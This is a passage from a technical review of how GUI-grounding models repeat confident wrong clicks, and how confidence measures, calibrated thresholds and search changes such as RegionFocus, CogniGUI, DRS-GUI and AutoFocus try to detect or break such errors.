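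Even if widening the view at every alarm solved all 32 tasks in which the target really was missing, it would also disturb 179 searches whose crops still contained the target. GUI-Cursor clicks correctly in a little under two-thirds of the crops that contain the target. If false alarms fall evenly on its right and wrong clicks, about 115 of the 179 searches would have ended correctly. If widening made 28% of those 115 fail, the entire benefit would be lost. Zhao and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the low base rate and suggest rewarding the model during training for recognising whether a target is present.

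With a detection rate of 31%, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 20% to about 3.6% for half the alarms to be true. A search that runs the check on every crop would need an even lower false-alarm rate, because each check could raise another false alarm.

### Refusing impossible instructions on whole screens

Kwak and colleagues achieved a false-alarm rate that low on a different task, checking whether an instruction can be carried out on the screen at all. MEGA-GUI can use Gemini 2.5 Pro for this check before any search begins. They tested it on OSWorld-G's 54 impossible and 510 possible instructions.

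| Method | Impossible instructions caught | Possible instructions wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, without reasoning | 68.5% | 6.3% |
| Reasoning before the answer | 72.2% | 9.9% |
| Reasoning with explicit rules | 68.5% | 3.3% |
| Reasoning, screenshot enlarged twofold | 78.0% | 5.3% |
| Reasoning, screenshot enlarged threefold | 74.1% | 6.9% |

The chosen method has explicit rules that tell the model to answer "yes" if there is even slight evidence that the instruction can work. It caught 37 of the 54 impossible instructions and wrongly refused about 17 of the 510 possible ones, so roughly two in three refusals were right. With only 54 impossible instructions, the true detection rate could plausibly be from 55% to 79%.

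Most of the improvement over Gemini's earlier score of 38.9% came with asking about feasibility as a separate question, instead of requesting a click and relying on the model to refuse, since the plain yes-or-no prompt also caught 68.5%. Kwak and colleagues credit the improvement to making the model reason before it decides. Reasoning on its own brought more false alarms, which the explicit rules about when to say "yes" seem to have reduced.

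These results don't establish that a better model or prompt would solve GUI-Cursor's problem, because the tests differ as well as the models. Gemini is a much larger general-purpose model, while GUI-Cursor's model has 7 billion parameters and specialises in finding things to click. On a whole screen, an impossible instruction may ask for a feature that the visible application doesn't have, and the layout provides evidence of that. In a crop that has lost its target, the instruction suits the open application, related controls may fill the view, and the target is just outside the frame. The model has to recognise that the target is absent from a partial view in which it would fit.

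MEGA-GUI's check also runs only once, before the search starts, so it can confirm that the target is on the screen but can't detect when a later crop excludes it. Kwak and colleagues turned the check off for ScreenSpot-Pro because every task there has a target. If its 68.5% detection rate and 3.3% false-alarm rate held for crops, it would give about 71 true alarms and 30 false ones per 1,000 tasks, but results from whole screens don't justify expecting the same rates on crops.

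### Starting from a deliberately bad crop

*ZoomLynx* describes a cleaner test of recovery, using questions about photographs and other images instead of interfaces. The researchers forced the first crop to miss most of the region needed for the answer, then let the model continue. Every model received the same bad crop for a given question, so differences in the first guess could not affect the comparison. They used 150 questions from each of two benchmarks, ZoomBench and their own Aperture-580.

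The untrained model, Qwen3-VL-4B, zoomed at least once more on 83% of the ZoomBench questions and 95% of the Aperture-580 questions. A later crop covered at least half the right region on 53% and 70% of the questions, respectively. The model both found the region and answered correctly on only 29% and 41%.

After training that included corrected versions of its own failed searches, the model found the region again in 57% of the ZoomBench questions and also answered correctly in 36%. In the Aperture-580 questions, it found the region again in 89% and also answered correctly in 56%. Training can therefore partly improve recovery, although on ZoomBench it only slightly increased how often the model found the region again.

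The model in these tests kept the original image throughout and could request a crop anywhere in it, whereas MEGA-GUI's model receives only the current crop and depends on the search rule to widen it. Even with the whole image available, the untrained model failed to return to the right region in nearly half of the ZoomBench questions, and in 17% it never looked again.

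## Measurements of confidence in wrong clicks

If a model's confidence dropped whenever it picked the wrong element, a search rule could use the drop as a signal to look elsewhere. Kwak and colleagues didn't measure the confidence they attribute to Gemini's repeated wrong coordinates, but other researchers have measured the confidence of grounding models on single guesses. These models are usually more confident in correct clicks than in wrong ones, but there is much less evidence that any confidence measure can distinguish a correct answer from a wrong one that the model gives every time.

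### Four ways to measure confidence

**Token probability and entropy.** For each digit of a coordinate, the model computes a score z, called a logit, for every possible token (a digit, word or symbol), and converts the scores to probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The probability of the chosen token is the simplest measure of confidence. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the options:

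H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

If one digit has all the probability, the entropy is 0 bits. It is 1 bit if two digits share the probability equally, and 3.3 bits if all ten do. The formula doesn't depend on which digit is correct, so a model that puts 99% on a wrong digit has the same entropy as one that puts 99% on the right one.

**Agreement among samples.** Researchers can ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness, and measure how far apart the answers are. A setting called temperature controls the randomness by dividing the logits before they are converted to probabilities. At 1.0 the samples follow the model's own probabilities, and lower settings make its top choice more likely.

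**Stated confidence** is the number a model gives for how sure it is, either along with the click or in answer to a second question. In a variant called P(True), researchers show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and record the probability the model assigns to the word "True".

**Probes of internal states.** A probe is a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether an answer is wrong. Researchers train it on examples labeled right or wrong. A related method measures how far the activations are from those typical of right answers. Both methods need access to the activations, which companies that sell models over the internet don't provide.

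Most studies compare these measures by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong click gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. A useless measure has an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1. But a measure can have a high AUROC and still completely fail to detect repeated errors. Suppose 80% of wrong clicks always get higher uncertainty scores than right ones, while the other 20% are repeated errors that the measure can't distinguish from right clicks. The AUROC would be 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9.

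### How sharply the model prefers one digit

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding GUI Agent Localization Biases through Logit Sharpness*, placed icons at random on Windows wallpapers and asked small grounding models to find one of them. Because they knew where every icon was, they could sort the answers into four types:

- A correct response falls inside the target.
- A biased hallucination falls outside the target but within a set distance of it.
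- A misleading hallucination falls in or near another icon.
- A confusion hallucination isn't near any icon.

About 59% of the answers were correct. Biased and misleading hallucinations each made up about a fifth, and confusion hallucinations 1.4%.

Of these error types, a misleading hallucination is the closest to fixation on a distractor. However, the sorting procedure checks the distance to the target first, so a click on a wrong element right beside the target counts as biased. In MEGA-GUI's example of a layers panel, a click on the row next to the target could count as biased.

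To measure confidence, Tao and colleagues devised the Peak Sharpness Score. It uses the digit that matters most for a coordinate's value, such as the 7 in 0.71. They arrange the model's values for the digits 0 to 9 in order, average the slopes on each side of the highest value, m, and combine the two averages. They then multiply the result by m and a constant. Most of the intermediate values cancel out, which leaves

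PSS = m × (m − (v₀ + v₉) / 2)

where v₀ and v₉ are the values for the digits 0 and 9. Tao and colleagues wanted a score that rewards a single smooth peak, with 5 and 7 as the next most likely digits after 6. The published formula can't do this, because it ignores every digit except the top one and the two at the ends. If the inputs are probabilities, a model torn between 4 and 7 scores 0.25, and so does a model torn between 4 and 5. If the top digit is 0 or 9, a different formula gives a completely certain answer 0.22 instead of 1, which makes clicks near the edge of the screen look hesitant. The score is therefore best read as a rough measure of how strongly the model prefers its top digit.

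They computed it on ScreenSpot, an older and easier benchmark than ScreenSpot-Pro. ScreenSpot records only the target's position, so they had to combine misleading and confusion hallucinations. The table gives the average scores.

| Model | Correct | Biased | Other wrong clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| ShowUI-2B | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| UGround-V1-2B | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.25 |

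For the two specialised models, clicks far from the target were clearly less sharp on average than correct clicks. But the scores within each group varied widely, with standard deviations of about 0.3. If the scores were normally distributed, a correct click would score higher than a click far from the target about 76% of the time for UGround, 66% for ShowUI and 52% for Qwen2-VL-7B. Many wrong clicks must therefore have been as sharp as correct ones.

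Tao and colleagues also report perplexity separately for each of the four types. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the chosen tokens' probabilities.

| Type of answer | Perplexity | Typical probability per token |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.12 | 89% |
| Biased | 1.17 | 85% |
| Misleading | 1.30 | 77% |
| Confusion | 1.33 | 75% |

So the model was less sure when it clicked on the wrong icon, but it still gave each token it wrote a high probability.

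Tao and colleagues also cropped the screenshot around the first guess, keeping 80% of its width and height, and asked again. Both correct and wrong answers became sharper. For UGround, the average sharpness of wrong clicks away from the target rose from 0.25 to 0.46, close to the 0.52 for correct clicks on the full screenshot. Correct clicks rose to 0.66. A search rule that treated rising sharpness as progress would therefore often be wrong. However, the averages before and after cropping cover different errors because the crop changed which answers were wrong, and Tao and colleagues don't report how many wrong answers stayed in the same place.

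*Entropy-Aware GUI Grounding*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, uses entropy instead of sharpness. It reports that the entropy of the model's output tokens is "strongly correlated with model failures" and describes a way to use entropy to improve grounding on two benchmarks without retraining the model. As with AUROC, the overall correlation can be strong even if a minority of wrong answers have low entropy.

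### SafeGround's ten samples

*SafeGround* (Wang, Fan and Wang, 2026) measures agreement among a model's sampled answers and uses it to decide whether to click at all. The system needs only the model's answers, so in principle it would work with a commercial model. It samples ten answers at temperature 1.0 and picks one at random as the proposed click. It then divides the screenshot into small square patches and counts how many answers fall in each. It discards patches with less than about 30% of the highest count and merges neighbouring patches that remain into regions.

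Each region gets a score S, the average share of the answers per patch. The system ranks the regions by score, and rescales the scores to shares p that add up to one. With M regions, it computes three measures of dispersion:

Top-candidate ambiguity = 1 − (S₁ − S₂) / S₁
Informational dispersion = −(1 / log M) × Σ pᵢ log pᵢ
Concentration deficit = 1 − Σ pᵢ²

The first measure is high when the two leading regions are nearly tied. The second is entropy, applied to regions instead of digits, and the third is high when no region dominates. The final uncertainty score weights them 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, respectively.

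Wang, Fan and Wang tested the dispersion score on ScreenSpot-Pro with six grounding models. Its AUROC ranged from 0.63 for GTA1-7B to 0.82 for a version of GUI-Actor, and was 0.02 to 0.05 higher than that of average token probability in every case where they could compare the two. With Holo1.5-3B, lowering the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 0.3 reduced the AUROC from 0.81 to 0.68, presumably because less random samples agree more often whether or not they are right.

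The system next needs a threshold above which it rejects the click or passes the task to a stronger model. The user chooses a risk level, which is the largest acceptable share of errors among accepted clicks. The system tries each possible threshold on tasks with known answers and counts the accepted clicks and the errors among them. From those counts it computes the highest plausible error rate at 95% confidence, and it keeps the most permissive threshold for which this rate is within the risk level. If the system accepts 200 clicks at some threshold and 55 are wrong, the observed error rate is 27.5% and the highest plausible rate is about 33%, which would satisfy a risk level of 34%.

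A risk level of 0.34 allows about one in three accepted clicks to be wrong. This is better than accepting every click from Holo1.5-7B, which was wrong on 48% of tasks. When Gemini 3 Pro handled the tasks rejected at this level, the combined system was right 58.7% of the time, compared with 53.3% for Gemini alone. But that error rate is far too high for payments or deletions, the kind of action that Wang, Fan and Wang want to protect.

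### Ten samples on the same wrong icon

If all ten samples land in the same patch of a distractor icon, there is only one region, so the concentration deficit is zero. For a single region, SafeGround sets the top-candidate ambiguity to at least 0.1. The formula for informational dispersion gives zero divided by zero, so it is sensible to treat this term as zero. The uncertainty score is then 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02.

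The next table compares this with samples that fall on two separate icons, with one patch for each.

| Samples on each icon | Ambiguity | Informational dispersion | Concentration deficit | Uncertainty score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 8 and 2 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 7 and 3 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| 5 and 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

This click has the lowest possible score, 0.02, so any threshold that accepts any clicks will accept it. The score would be the same if all ten samples had landed on the target. If two samples had landed on the right icon, the score would rise only to 0.04, because SafeGround discards samples that fall below the 30% cut-off.

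More samples don't help when the model is confidently wrong. If it puts 99% of its probability on the distractor, all ten samples will land there about 90% of the time. With 100 samples, one or two will probably land elsewhere, but again too few to count. Extra samples estimate the model's probabilities more precisely but don't correct them. In Wang, Fan and Wang's test with UI-TARS-1.5-7B, going from 5 to 10 samples improved AUROC, but going from 10 to 15 made hardly any difference.

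They acknowledge that the method is less informative for highly deterministic models. This is relevant because Kwak and colleagues describe UI-TARS-72B's tendency toward familiar icons as a "deterministic bias".

SafeGround's results also contain indirect evidence that consistent errors are common in at least one model. For GTA1-7B, no threshold satisfied a risk level of 0.34, 0.38 or even 0.42. Wang, Fan and Wang explain that some wrong predictions have such low uncertainty that a threshold can't separate them from right ones. They used a fifth of ScreenSpot-Pro for calibration, about 316 tasks. A threshold that accepted 100 of those clicks would have satisfied the 0.42 level with up to 33 errors, so roughly a third or more of GTA1-7B's 100 most consistent clicks were probably wrong. GTA1-7B also made the fewest predictions per search in MEGA-GUI, which ends a search after three nearby answers.

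### What the calibration guarantees

The guarantee limits the average error rate over accepted clicks, but not the error rate on any one screen or kind of screen.

Suppose that 10% of accepted clicks are on layers panels and 90% of those are wrong, while 20% of the other accepted clicks are wrong. The overall error rate is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 27%, which is within a limit of 34%. The calibration has worked as intended, even though the system almost always clicks the wrong row of a layers panel. If half of the accepted clicks for one designer were on layers panels, the error rate would be 55%. The guarantee doesn't apply to that designer, because it assumes that new tasks come from the same mix as the calibration tasks.

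An iterative search also breaks this assumption. After a wrong first guess, the model receives a crop centred on the distractor, which is very different from the whole screenshots used for calibration. Calibrating a separate threshold for each round on crops from real searches would control the average risk over those crops, but a search that repeats one error for several rounds would still count as several low-risk clicks.

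The mathematics also has a small gap. Wang, Fan and Wang prove the 95% guarantee for a single threshold, but the system tries hundreds and keeps the most permissive one that passes. Testing many thresholds makes it more likely that a bad one passes by chance, so the true confidence may be below 95%. In their experiments, however, the average error rate stayed within the limit for every model.

### Twenty-seven measures compared

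*Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) uses the ARGUS benchmark to compare 27 measures of confidence. The comparison covers four open models and three commercial ones on ScreenSpot-Pro, ScreenSpot-V2, OSWorld-G and UI-Vision. Only eight of the measures could be applied to the commercial models, because their token probabilities and internal states aren't available.

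The table gives the AUROC on ScreenSpot-Pro for one measure of each main kind. Stated confidence here is a number the model outputs with its click.

| Model | Token entropy | Agreement among five samples | Stated confidence | Probe of internal states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.839 | 0.795 | 0.587 | 0.883 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.743 | 0.505 | 0.654 | 0.889 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 0.722 | 0.813 | 0.582 | 0.877 |
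| POINTS-GUI-G-8B | 0.780 | 0.621 | 0.481 | 0.881 |
| GPT-5.4 | n/a | 0.702 | 0.711 | n/a |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | n/a | 0.684 | 0.695 | n/a |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | n/a | 0.733 | 0.817 | n/a |

Methods based on internal states were the most reliable. They came first in 13 of the 16 combinations of open model and dataset.

The result for Qwen2.5-VL-72B on ScreenSpot-Pro is the most relevant to fixation. Agreement among the model's samples detected errors no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.505. If we treat the measure as a yes or no for disagreement, the samples disagreed only about one percentage point more often on wrong clicks than on right ones. On OSWorld-G, the same model and measure scored 0.771, which by the same reading means a gap of about 54 points. The most likely explanation is that the five samples almost always landed together on ScreenSpot-Pro. If so, the model often gave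 the same wrong answer five times, since it was wrong on 55% of the tasks.

The probe nevertheless scored 0.889 on these tasks. If the samples did nearly always agree, this score is close to direct evidence that the model's internal state can be used to distinguish unanimous wrong answers from unanimous right ones. This is the most encouraging result for detecting when a search is stuck. However, Kumar and colleagues don't report how often the samples agreed, and too little randomness in that one run could have produced the same pattern. The probe may also have learned which tasks are hard, such as those with tiny icons, without detecting anything about the particular answer. That would be useful as a warning, but it wouldn't indicate whether the search should stay in a region or leave.

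*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) examines self-consistent errors, in which a language model gives the same wrong answer in repeated samples. Larger models made fewer inconsistent errors but as many or more self-consistent ones. All four types of detection method tested performed poorly on self-consistent errors. Adding information from a second model's internal states improved detection, because different models often make different self-consistent errors. The same approach might work for grounding, but the second model would have to check every answer, not only disagreements as in GroundCascade.

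#### Why results for open models don't carry over

Kumar and colleagues also asked whether a measure that works well for one combination of model and dataset will work well for another. They ranked the measures by AUROC for each combination, then computed the correlation between pairs of rankings. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order.

| Comparison | Mean correlation |
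|---|---|
| Same open model, different datasets | 0.79 |
| Different open models, same dataset | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B and commercial models, same dataset | 0.08 |

The last figure comes from 12 comparisons that ranged from −0.76 to 0.88, using the eight measures available for both. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.22 to 0.37, so there may be a modest relation or none. Someone who wants to detect Gemini's errors therefore can't choose a measure by testing it on an open model. The most reliable measures aren't available for Gemini anyway, so nobody outside Google could use a probe to investigate the fixation that Kwak and colleagues saw.

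Stated confidence appears to be the best available measure for Gemini. On ScreenSpot-Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro's AUROC rose to 0.856 when Kumar and colleagues used a second step to ask for its confidence. On ScreenSpot-V2 it reached 0.966, the highest in the study. Kumar and colleagues consider that signal genuine because the scores fell into two groups, with 95% of clicks correct in one and 2% in the other.

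But Gemini clicked correctly on only 45% of ScreenSpot-V2, where even the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 88%. About a tenth of Gemini's clicks mixed two coordinate formats, and Kumar and colleagues' software rejected them. Many of its errors may therefore have been formatting errors, and a model that can flag those may not be able to flag a click on a look-alike icon.

#### How large a safe region would be

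ARGUS also tests a guarantee about location. The system draws a circle around a click, instead of accepting or rejecting it, and the circle should contain the centre of the target 90% of the time. In the simplest version, Kumar and colleagues measure how far clicks fall from their targets on the calibration tasks and choose the radius that covers 90% of those distances.

Depending on the open model, the radius was between 132 and 269 pixels on ScreenSpot-V2 and between 833 and 1,547 pixels on ScreenSpot-Pro. A circle with a radius of 1,080 pixels is as tall as a 4K screen, so for some models a crop large enough to be safe would remove little of the screen. Adjusting each circle to the estimated uncertainty made the circles smaller, by 27% for UI-TARS-1.5-7B, but this has the same weakness as SafeGround's threshold, because a confident wrong answer would get a small circle in the wrong place.

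### Confidence during a search

Almost all of these measurements concern a single guess on a whole screenshot. Kumar and colleagues chose this setting to isolate the click from planning and recovery, and they gave the commercial models no tools. GPT-5.4 scored 36.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro under these conditions, compared with a published 85.4% when it could crop and zoom repeatedly. Its confidence could be quite different during those longer searches. Tao and colleagues' crop test adds only one more look, and it reports averages over groups of answers rather than tracking each answer between looks.

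*Recurrent Latent Visual Search for GUI Grounding* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring confidence throughout a search. Its model, ReLaViS, searches in four internal steps without cropping the image. At each step it assigns a probability to each part of the screenshot, and these probabilities influence the next step. Because the probabilities are explicit, Wu and colleagues could compute the entropy of the distribution at every step.

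In all six successful searches shown, the entropy fell at each step while the probability on the target rose. In one of the three failures, the instruction referred to a watercolour brush. The search correctly narrowed to the brush toolbar but then selected the colour control instead of the brush. Narrowing therefore occurred in both successful and failed searches.

Nine examples can't show how often this happens. Wu and colleagues trained ReLaViS to narrow its focus from the whole interface to a single element, so its entropy would tend to fall whether or not it was focusing on the right element. Unlike in MEGA-GUI, the model never received a new crop around its own wrong guess.

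The claim that a model in a high-confidence error loop is confident is therefore still an inference. The single-guess studies make it plausible, since some wrong answers have low entropy or agree across samples. A direct test would record token probabilities, repeated samples and internal states on every crop, and compare searches that return to the same wrong point with searches that settle on the target. Several of the open models in these studies can already run MEGA-GUI's first stage or a similar search, so the test wouldn't need access to Gemini.

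## Trials of changes to the search

Researchers have changed iterative searches in ways that could stop a model from returning to the same wrong place. They have added a record of failed attempts, added a second program that advises where to look, or trained the model not to repeat itself. These changes usually raise accuracy, but higher accuracy doesn't show that searches get stuck less often. Only in the trials of two systems, CogniGUI and GUI-Cursor, did researchers come close to counting repeated attempts.

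### Marking failed attempts on the screenshot

RegionFocus is an add-on for existing agents that Luo, Logeswaran and colleagues (2025) describe in *Visual Test-time Scaling for GUI Agent Grounding*. It starts when something seems to have gone wrong, such as a click that changes nothing on a web page or an action that the agent keeps repeating without success. It then works as follows:

1. The model picks a point near the target, and the system cuts out crops of four fixed shapes around it.
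2. The model proposes an action in each crop.
3. The system marks the proposed clicks on the screenshot with pink stars, and the model chooses one.
4. If the chosen action has no effect, a star stays at the point of that attempt, and the next prompt tells the model to avoid starred points. Once an action takes effect, the system removes all the stars.

Luo and colleagues first listed the earlier points as text coordinates, but the model often returned to similar points even though the prompt told it not to. They compared stars with text on part of WebVoyager, a benchmark of tasks on 15 real websites. A 7-billion-parameter version of UI-TARS scored 43.2% with stars and 37.2% with text. The text version also replaced the stars in step 3, so some of the difference may come from a better choice between candidates rather than better memory. The comparison doesn't include the number of revisits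 under either method.

Jiang and colleagues found that a red cross on the previous click made UI-TARS-1.5-7B less accurate, which seems to conflict with this result. However, they marked the previous click in every round, even when it was right or nearly right, while RegionFocus leaves a mark only after an attempt has failed. A Bayesian search also relies on knowing that a look has failed.

RegionFocus's memory offers little protection against a distractor that is itself a working control, because a web page can show that a click had no effect but not that it hit the wrong target. If an agent selects the wrong row of a layers panel, the row lights up, and RegionFocus would probably treat the action as successful and remove its stars.

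ScreenSpot-Pro has only still images, so clicks have no effect. On this benchmark, RegionFocus marks the first prediction with a star and asks the model that made it whether it is correct. Qwen2.5-VL-72B's accuracy rose from 47.8% to 61.6% with RegionFocus. Most of this gain probably comes from cropping and choosing between candidates, because there are no failed clicks to record.

On WebVoyager, RegionFocus raised UI-TARS-72B's success rate by about a third in relative terms. The agent also took about 20% more steps in the browser, not counting the extra predictions inside RegionFocus, which started 5.8 times per run on average. It isn't clear from the step counts whether the additional steps were useful work on tasks that the agent would otherwise have abandoned or more failed attempts.

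### Removing failed elements from a list

A star still leaves the model free to choose the same element again. CogniGUI, which Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025) present in *Learning, Reasoning, Refinement*, works from a list of elements and directs the model away from those that have failed. A program called OmniParser V2 first finds the buttons, icons and text on the screen. A component called SPOT then gives each element a relevance score:

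R = 0.35 × B + 0.65 × similarity

B depends on whether the element is interactive, and the last term measures how close the element's meaning is to the instruction's. SPOT passes the most relevant elements to the grounding model. After a failed attempt, it updates the list so that the model concentrates on the remaining elements.

Suppose a model always clicks the element it ranks highest, and the target ranks fourth. Without a record of failures, the model could click the top-ranked element forever. If the system removes each failed element, the model reaches the target on its fourth attempt, even though its ranking hasn't changed.

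Wei and colleagues tested this on their own benchmark, ScreenSeek, which allows up to 20 attempts at each step. The score is the fewest steps a human expert needs, divided by the number of attempts the model makes. A one-click task scores 1 if the first attempt is right, 0.5 if the second is, and 0 if all 20 fail.

| Tasks | Without SPOT | With SPOT |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile, one screen | 0.33 | 0.65 |
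| Web, one screen | 0.42 | 0.72 |
| Desktop, one screen | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| Mobile, several screens | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| Web, several screens | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| Desktop, several screens | 0.54 | 0.75 |

Five prompting methods, including step-by-step reasoning, helped much less. None scored above 0.46 on the one-screen tasks.

This is stronger evidence about repetition than an accuracy figure because the score counts attempts. But the average can rise through better first clicks as well as fewer repeats, and removing SPOT also takes away the relevance scores, which affect the first click. On ScreenSpot, where one click normally decides each task, accuracy on desktop icons fell from 82.1% to 71.4% without SPOT. If the model had only one attempt, a record of failures can't explain that drop.

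In the same experiments, Wei and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL a history of its failed attempts and sampled its answers at a high temperature to make them more varied. The 3-billion-parameter version still scored 0.00 on one-screen tasks on all three platforms, so it found almost none of the targets in 20 attempts. The 7-billion-parameter version scored between 0.00 and 0.09. These tasks came from ones that Qwen2.5-VL had already failed, so low scores were likely. Even so, the model rarely corrected its errors when given both the history and the added randomness. The scores don't show whether it kept returning to one distractor or tried many different wrong elements.

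Elimination also requires the agent to be able to tell when an attempt has failed. A benchmark can compare each click with the known answer, but a real application may respond normally to the wrong click. Some wrong clicks also do damage, such as deleting a file, so an agent can't always work through its list safely.

### Using a second source of evidence

If one model repeats its errors, asking it again adds little information. A separate program that makes different errors can add much more.

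Suppose the model is right 70% of the time, the program picks the right region 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. When either is wrong, it picks one of ten distractors at random. Both are right in 56% of cases (0.7 × 0.8), and both pick the same distractor in 0.6% (0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1). When they agree, they are right about 99% of the time. Disagreement between them is a reason to search elsewhere.

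DRS-GUI takes its evidence about regions from outside the grounding model, though it divides the work between the two sources instead of comparing their answers. As Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) explain in *DRS-GUI*, the system first chooses a region, and only then does the grounding model predict a point inside it. OmniParser V2 lists the elements, and a text model scores how well each description matches the instruction. Using these scores, the search can change the region in three ways:

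- **Focus** draws a tight box around the most relevant elements, after removing any that lie far from the rest.
- **Shift** moves to relevant elements outside the current region and limits the overlap between the old region and the new one.
- **Scatter** widens the region to include relevant elements outside it, up to 1.5 times the area.

MEGA-GUI widens its view only after an out-of-bounds prediction. DRS-GUI can shift or widen its view even if the grounding model would have chosen something inside the current region.

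#### Favouring options that the search has tried less

The system schedules these actions with Monte Carlo tree search, a method for exploring sequences of choices that is well known from programs that play Go. Each region is a point in a tree, and each action leads to a new region. When the search returns to a region it has already explored, it chooses the action a with the highest value of

Q(a) + c × √(ln V / V(a))

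Q(a) is the estimated quality of the regions that the action leads to, V is the number of visits to the current region, and V(a) is the number of times the search has chosen the action there. The constant c, set to 1 in these experiments, controls how strongly the search favours actions it has chosen less often.

Suppose that the search has visited a region six times, with these results.

| Action | Times chosen | Estimated quality | Bonus for few visits | Total |
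|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | 4 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 1.27 |
| Shift | 1 | 0.45 | 1.34 | 1.79 |
| Scatter | 1 | 0.40 | 1.34 | 1.74 |

The search chooses Shift, although Focus has led to better regions so far. Even with an estimated quality of zero, Shift would rank above Focus. The bonus works somewhat like inhibition of return in people, because it makes the search less likely to choose a frequently visited option without ruling that option out. DRS-GUI allows only eight rounds of search, so the bonus stays large throughout.

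#### How the system scores a region

The quality score is a weighted sum of three parts, with weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The first is the average relevance of the elements in the region, with less weight on elements that aren't interactive. The second is the share of the region's area that elements cover. The third, which is based on entropy, is high when a few elements account for most of the relevance.

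None of these parts comes from the grounding model, so that model's bias towards a particular icon can't draw the region search to it. But the text model has its own biases and may also connect "clear the search" with a recycle bin, in which case both would make the same error. The coverage score could also favour crowded panels, since it is higher for regions with many elements, whether or not those elements fit the instruction. Once the system has chosen a region, the grounding model makes the final choice alone, possibly with the distractor still in view.

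On ScreenSpot-Pro, DRS-GUI raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy from 26.8% to 40.9% and UGround-V1-7B's from 31.4% to 45.7%. On average, the chosen regions had 64% less area and 54% fewer elements than the full screenshots, so narrowing the search area could by itself account for much of the gain.

Liu and colleagues tested the separate effects of the three actions on the easier ScreenSpot-V2, using UGround-V1-7B. Accuracy rose from 87.6% to 89.8% with Focus alone, to 91.0% with Shift added and to 91.8% with all three. Shift and the widening action together added two points, nearly as much as Focus. In one of the paper's examples, the first region missed the target and a Shift brought it into view. The trials measured only accuracy, not how often such recoveries occurred or how often searches moved away from the right region.

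RegionFocus also improved when SAM, a model that divides images into objects, chose the crop around the agent's point. In the test on part of WebVoyager, accuracy rose from 43.2% with crops of fixed shapes to 46.5% with SAM. Accuracy was 28.1% when the agent had to draw the crop itself.

### Looking again only when in doubt

Extra looks take time and can spoil right answers, so some systems look again only when the first click seems uncertain. *AutoFocus* (Yao, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) uses one measure of uncertainty to trigger a second look and another to set how much of the screen that look covers.

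To decide whether to look again, AutoFocus marks the first click on the screenshot and asks Qwen2.5-VL whether the mark is on the target. If the answer is yes, the system accepts the click. Otherwise, the grounding model produces five sampled answers, and the system computes the perplexity of each answer's horizontal and vertical coordinates separately. The system multiplies each perplexity by a constant, usually 50, to get a spread σ for that direction:

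σₓ = 50 × PPLₓ
σᵧ = 50 × PPLᵧ

It uses these spreads to draw up to three crops around individual answers and two around the answers as a group. The grounding model makes a new prediction in each crop, and Qwen2.5-VL chooses between the results, which are marked on copies of the screenshot. A click that fails the first check can therefore require about 13 predictions or judgements.

With this design, the more certain the model is of an error, the smaller the area AutoFocus searches. Suppose that all five answers land on the same distractor with a perplexity of 1 (complete certainty), and that σ is in pixels. The spread is then 50 pixels in both directions, and the widest crop is eight times that, or 400 pixels. A target 300 pixels to one side would be outside every crop. The first check can correctly reject the click, but all the new predictions will still come from the area around the distractor.

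Yao and colleagues found that wrong clicks had higher perplexity than right ones on average, so the spread should be useful for many ordinary errors. They had to raise the constant from 50 to 80 for the GTA1 models, whose perplexity is systematically lower. This adjustment widens the crops for every answer by the same factor, so it doesn't help identify which confident answers are wrong.

Tests with Qwen2.5-VL-7B on ScreenSpot-Pro show where the gain comes from.

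| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One prediction | 26.8% |
| Several samples, no zoom | 27.5% |
| Full system, with one perplexity for both directions | 34.1% |
| Full system, without the visual comparison of candidates | 31.6% |
| Full system | 35.4% |

Sampling alone added only 0.7 points, which is consistent with the observation in *BAMI* that repeated samples from grounding models often overlap. Measuring horizontal and vertical uncertainty separately added 1.3 points, and comparing the candidates visually added 3.8. Most of the improvement therefore came from closer views and better selection of the final candidate.

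Yao and colleagues use Qwen2.5-VL as the checker for every grounding model, partly to avoid having a model approve its own errors. With this separate checker, UI-Venus-7B's score rose from 50.3% to 67.8%. But Qwen2.5-VL-72B gained almost as much, from 47.8% to 65.1%, with a checker of similar size from its own family. These results don't establish how much a separate checker helps, especially since UI-Venus also builds on Qwen2.5-VL and may share some of its biases.

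*UI-Zoomer* instead relies on repeated predictions, so it shares SafeGround's weakness and will probably accept a wrong click if the model predicts it every time. AutoFocus's visual check can reject such a click. The AutoFocus trials report accuracy, but not how often the check caught such a click or the second look led away from it.

### Training a model to move a cursor

Unlike the changes described so far, GUI-Cursor alters the grounding model itself. Zhao and colleagues trained it to search, using rewards that depend on the whole path. Training made sense because the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B had lost more than half its accuracy when it had to search by moving a cursor.

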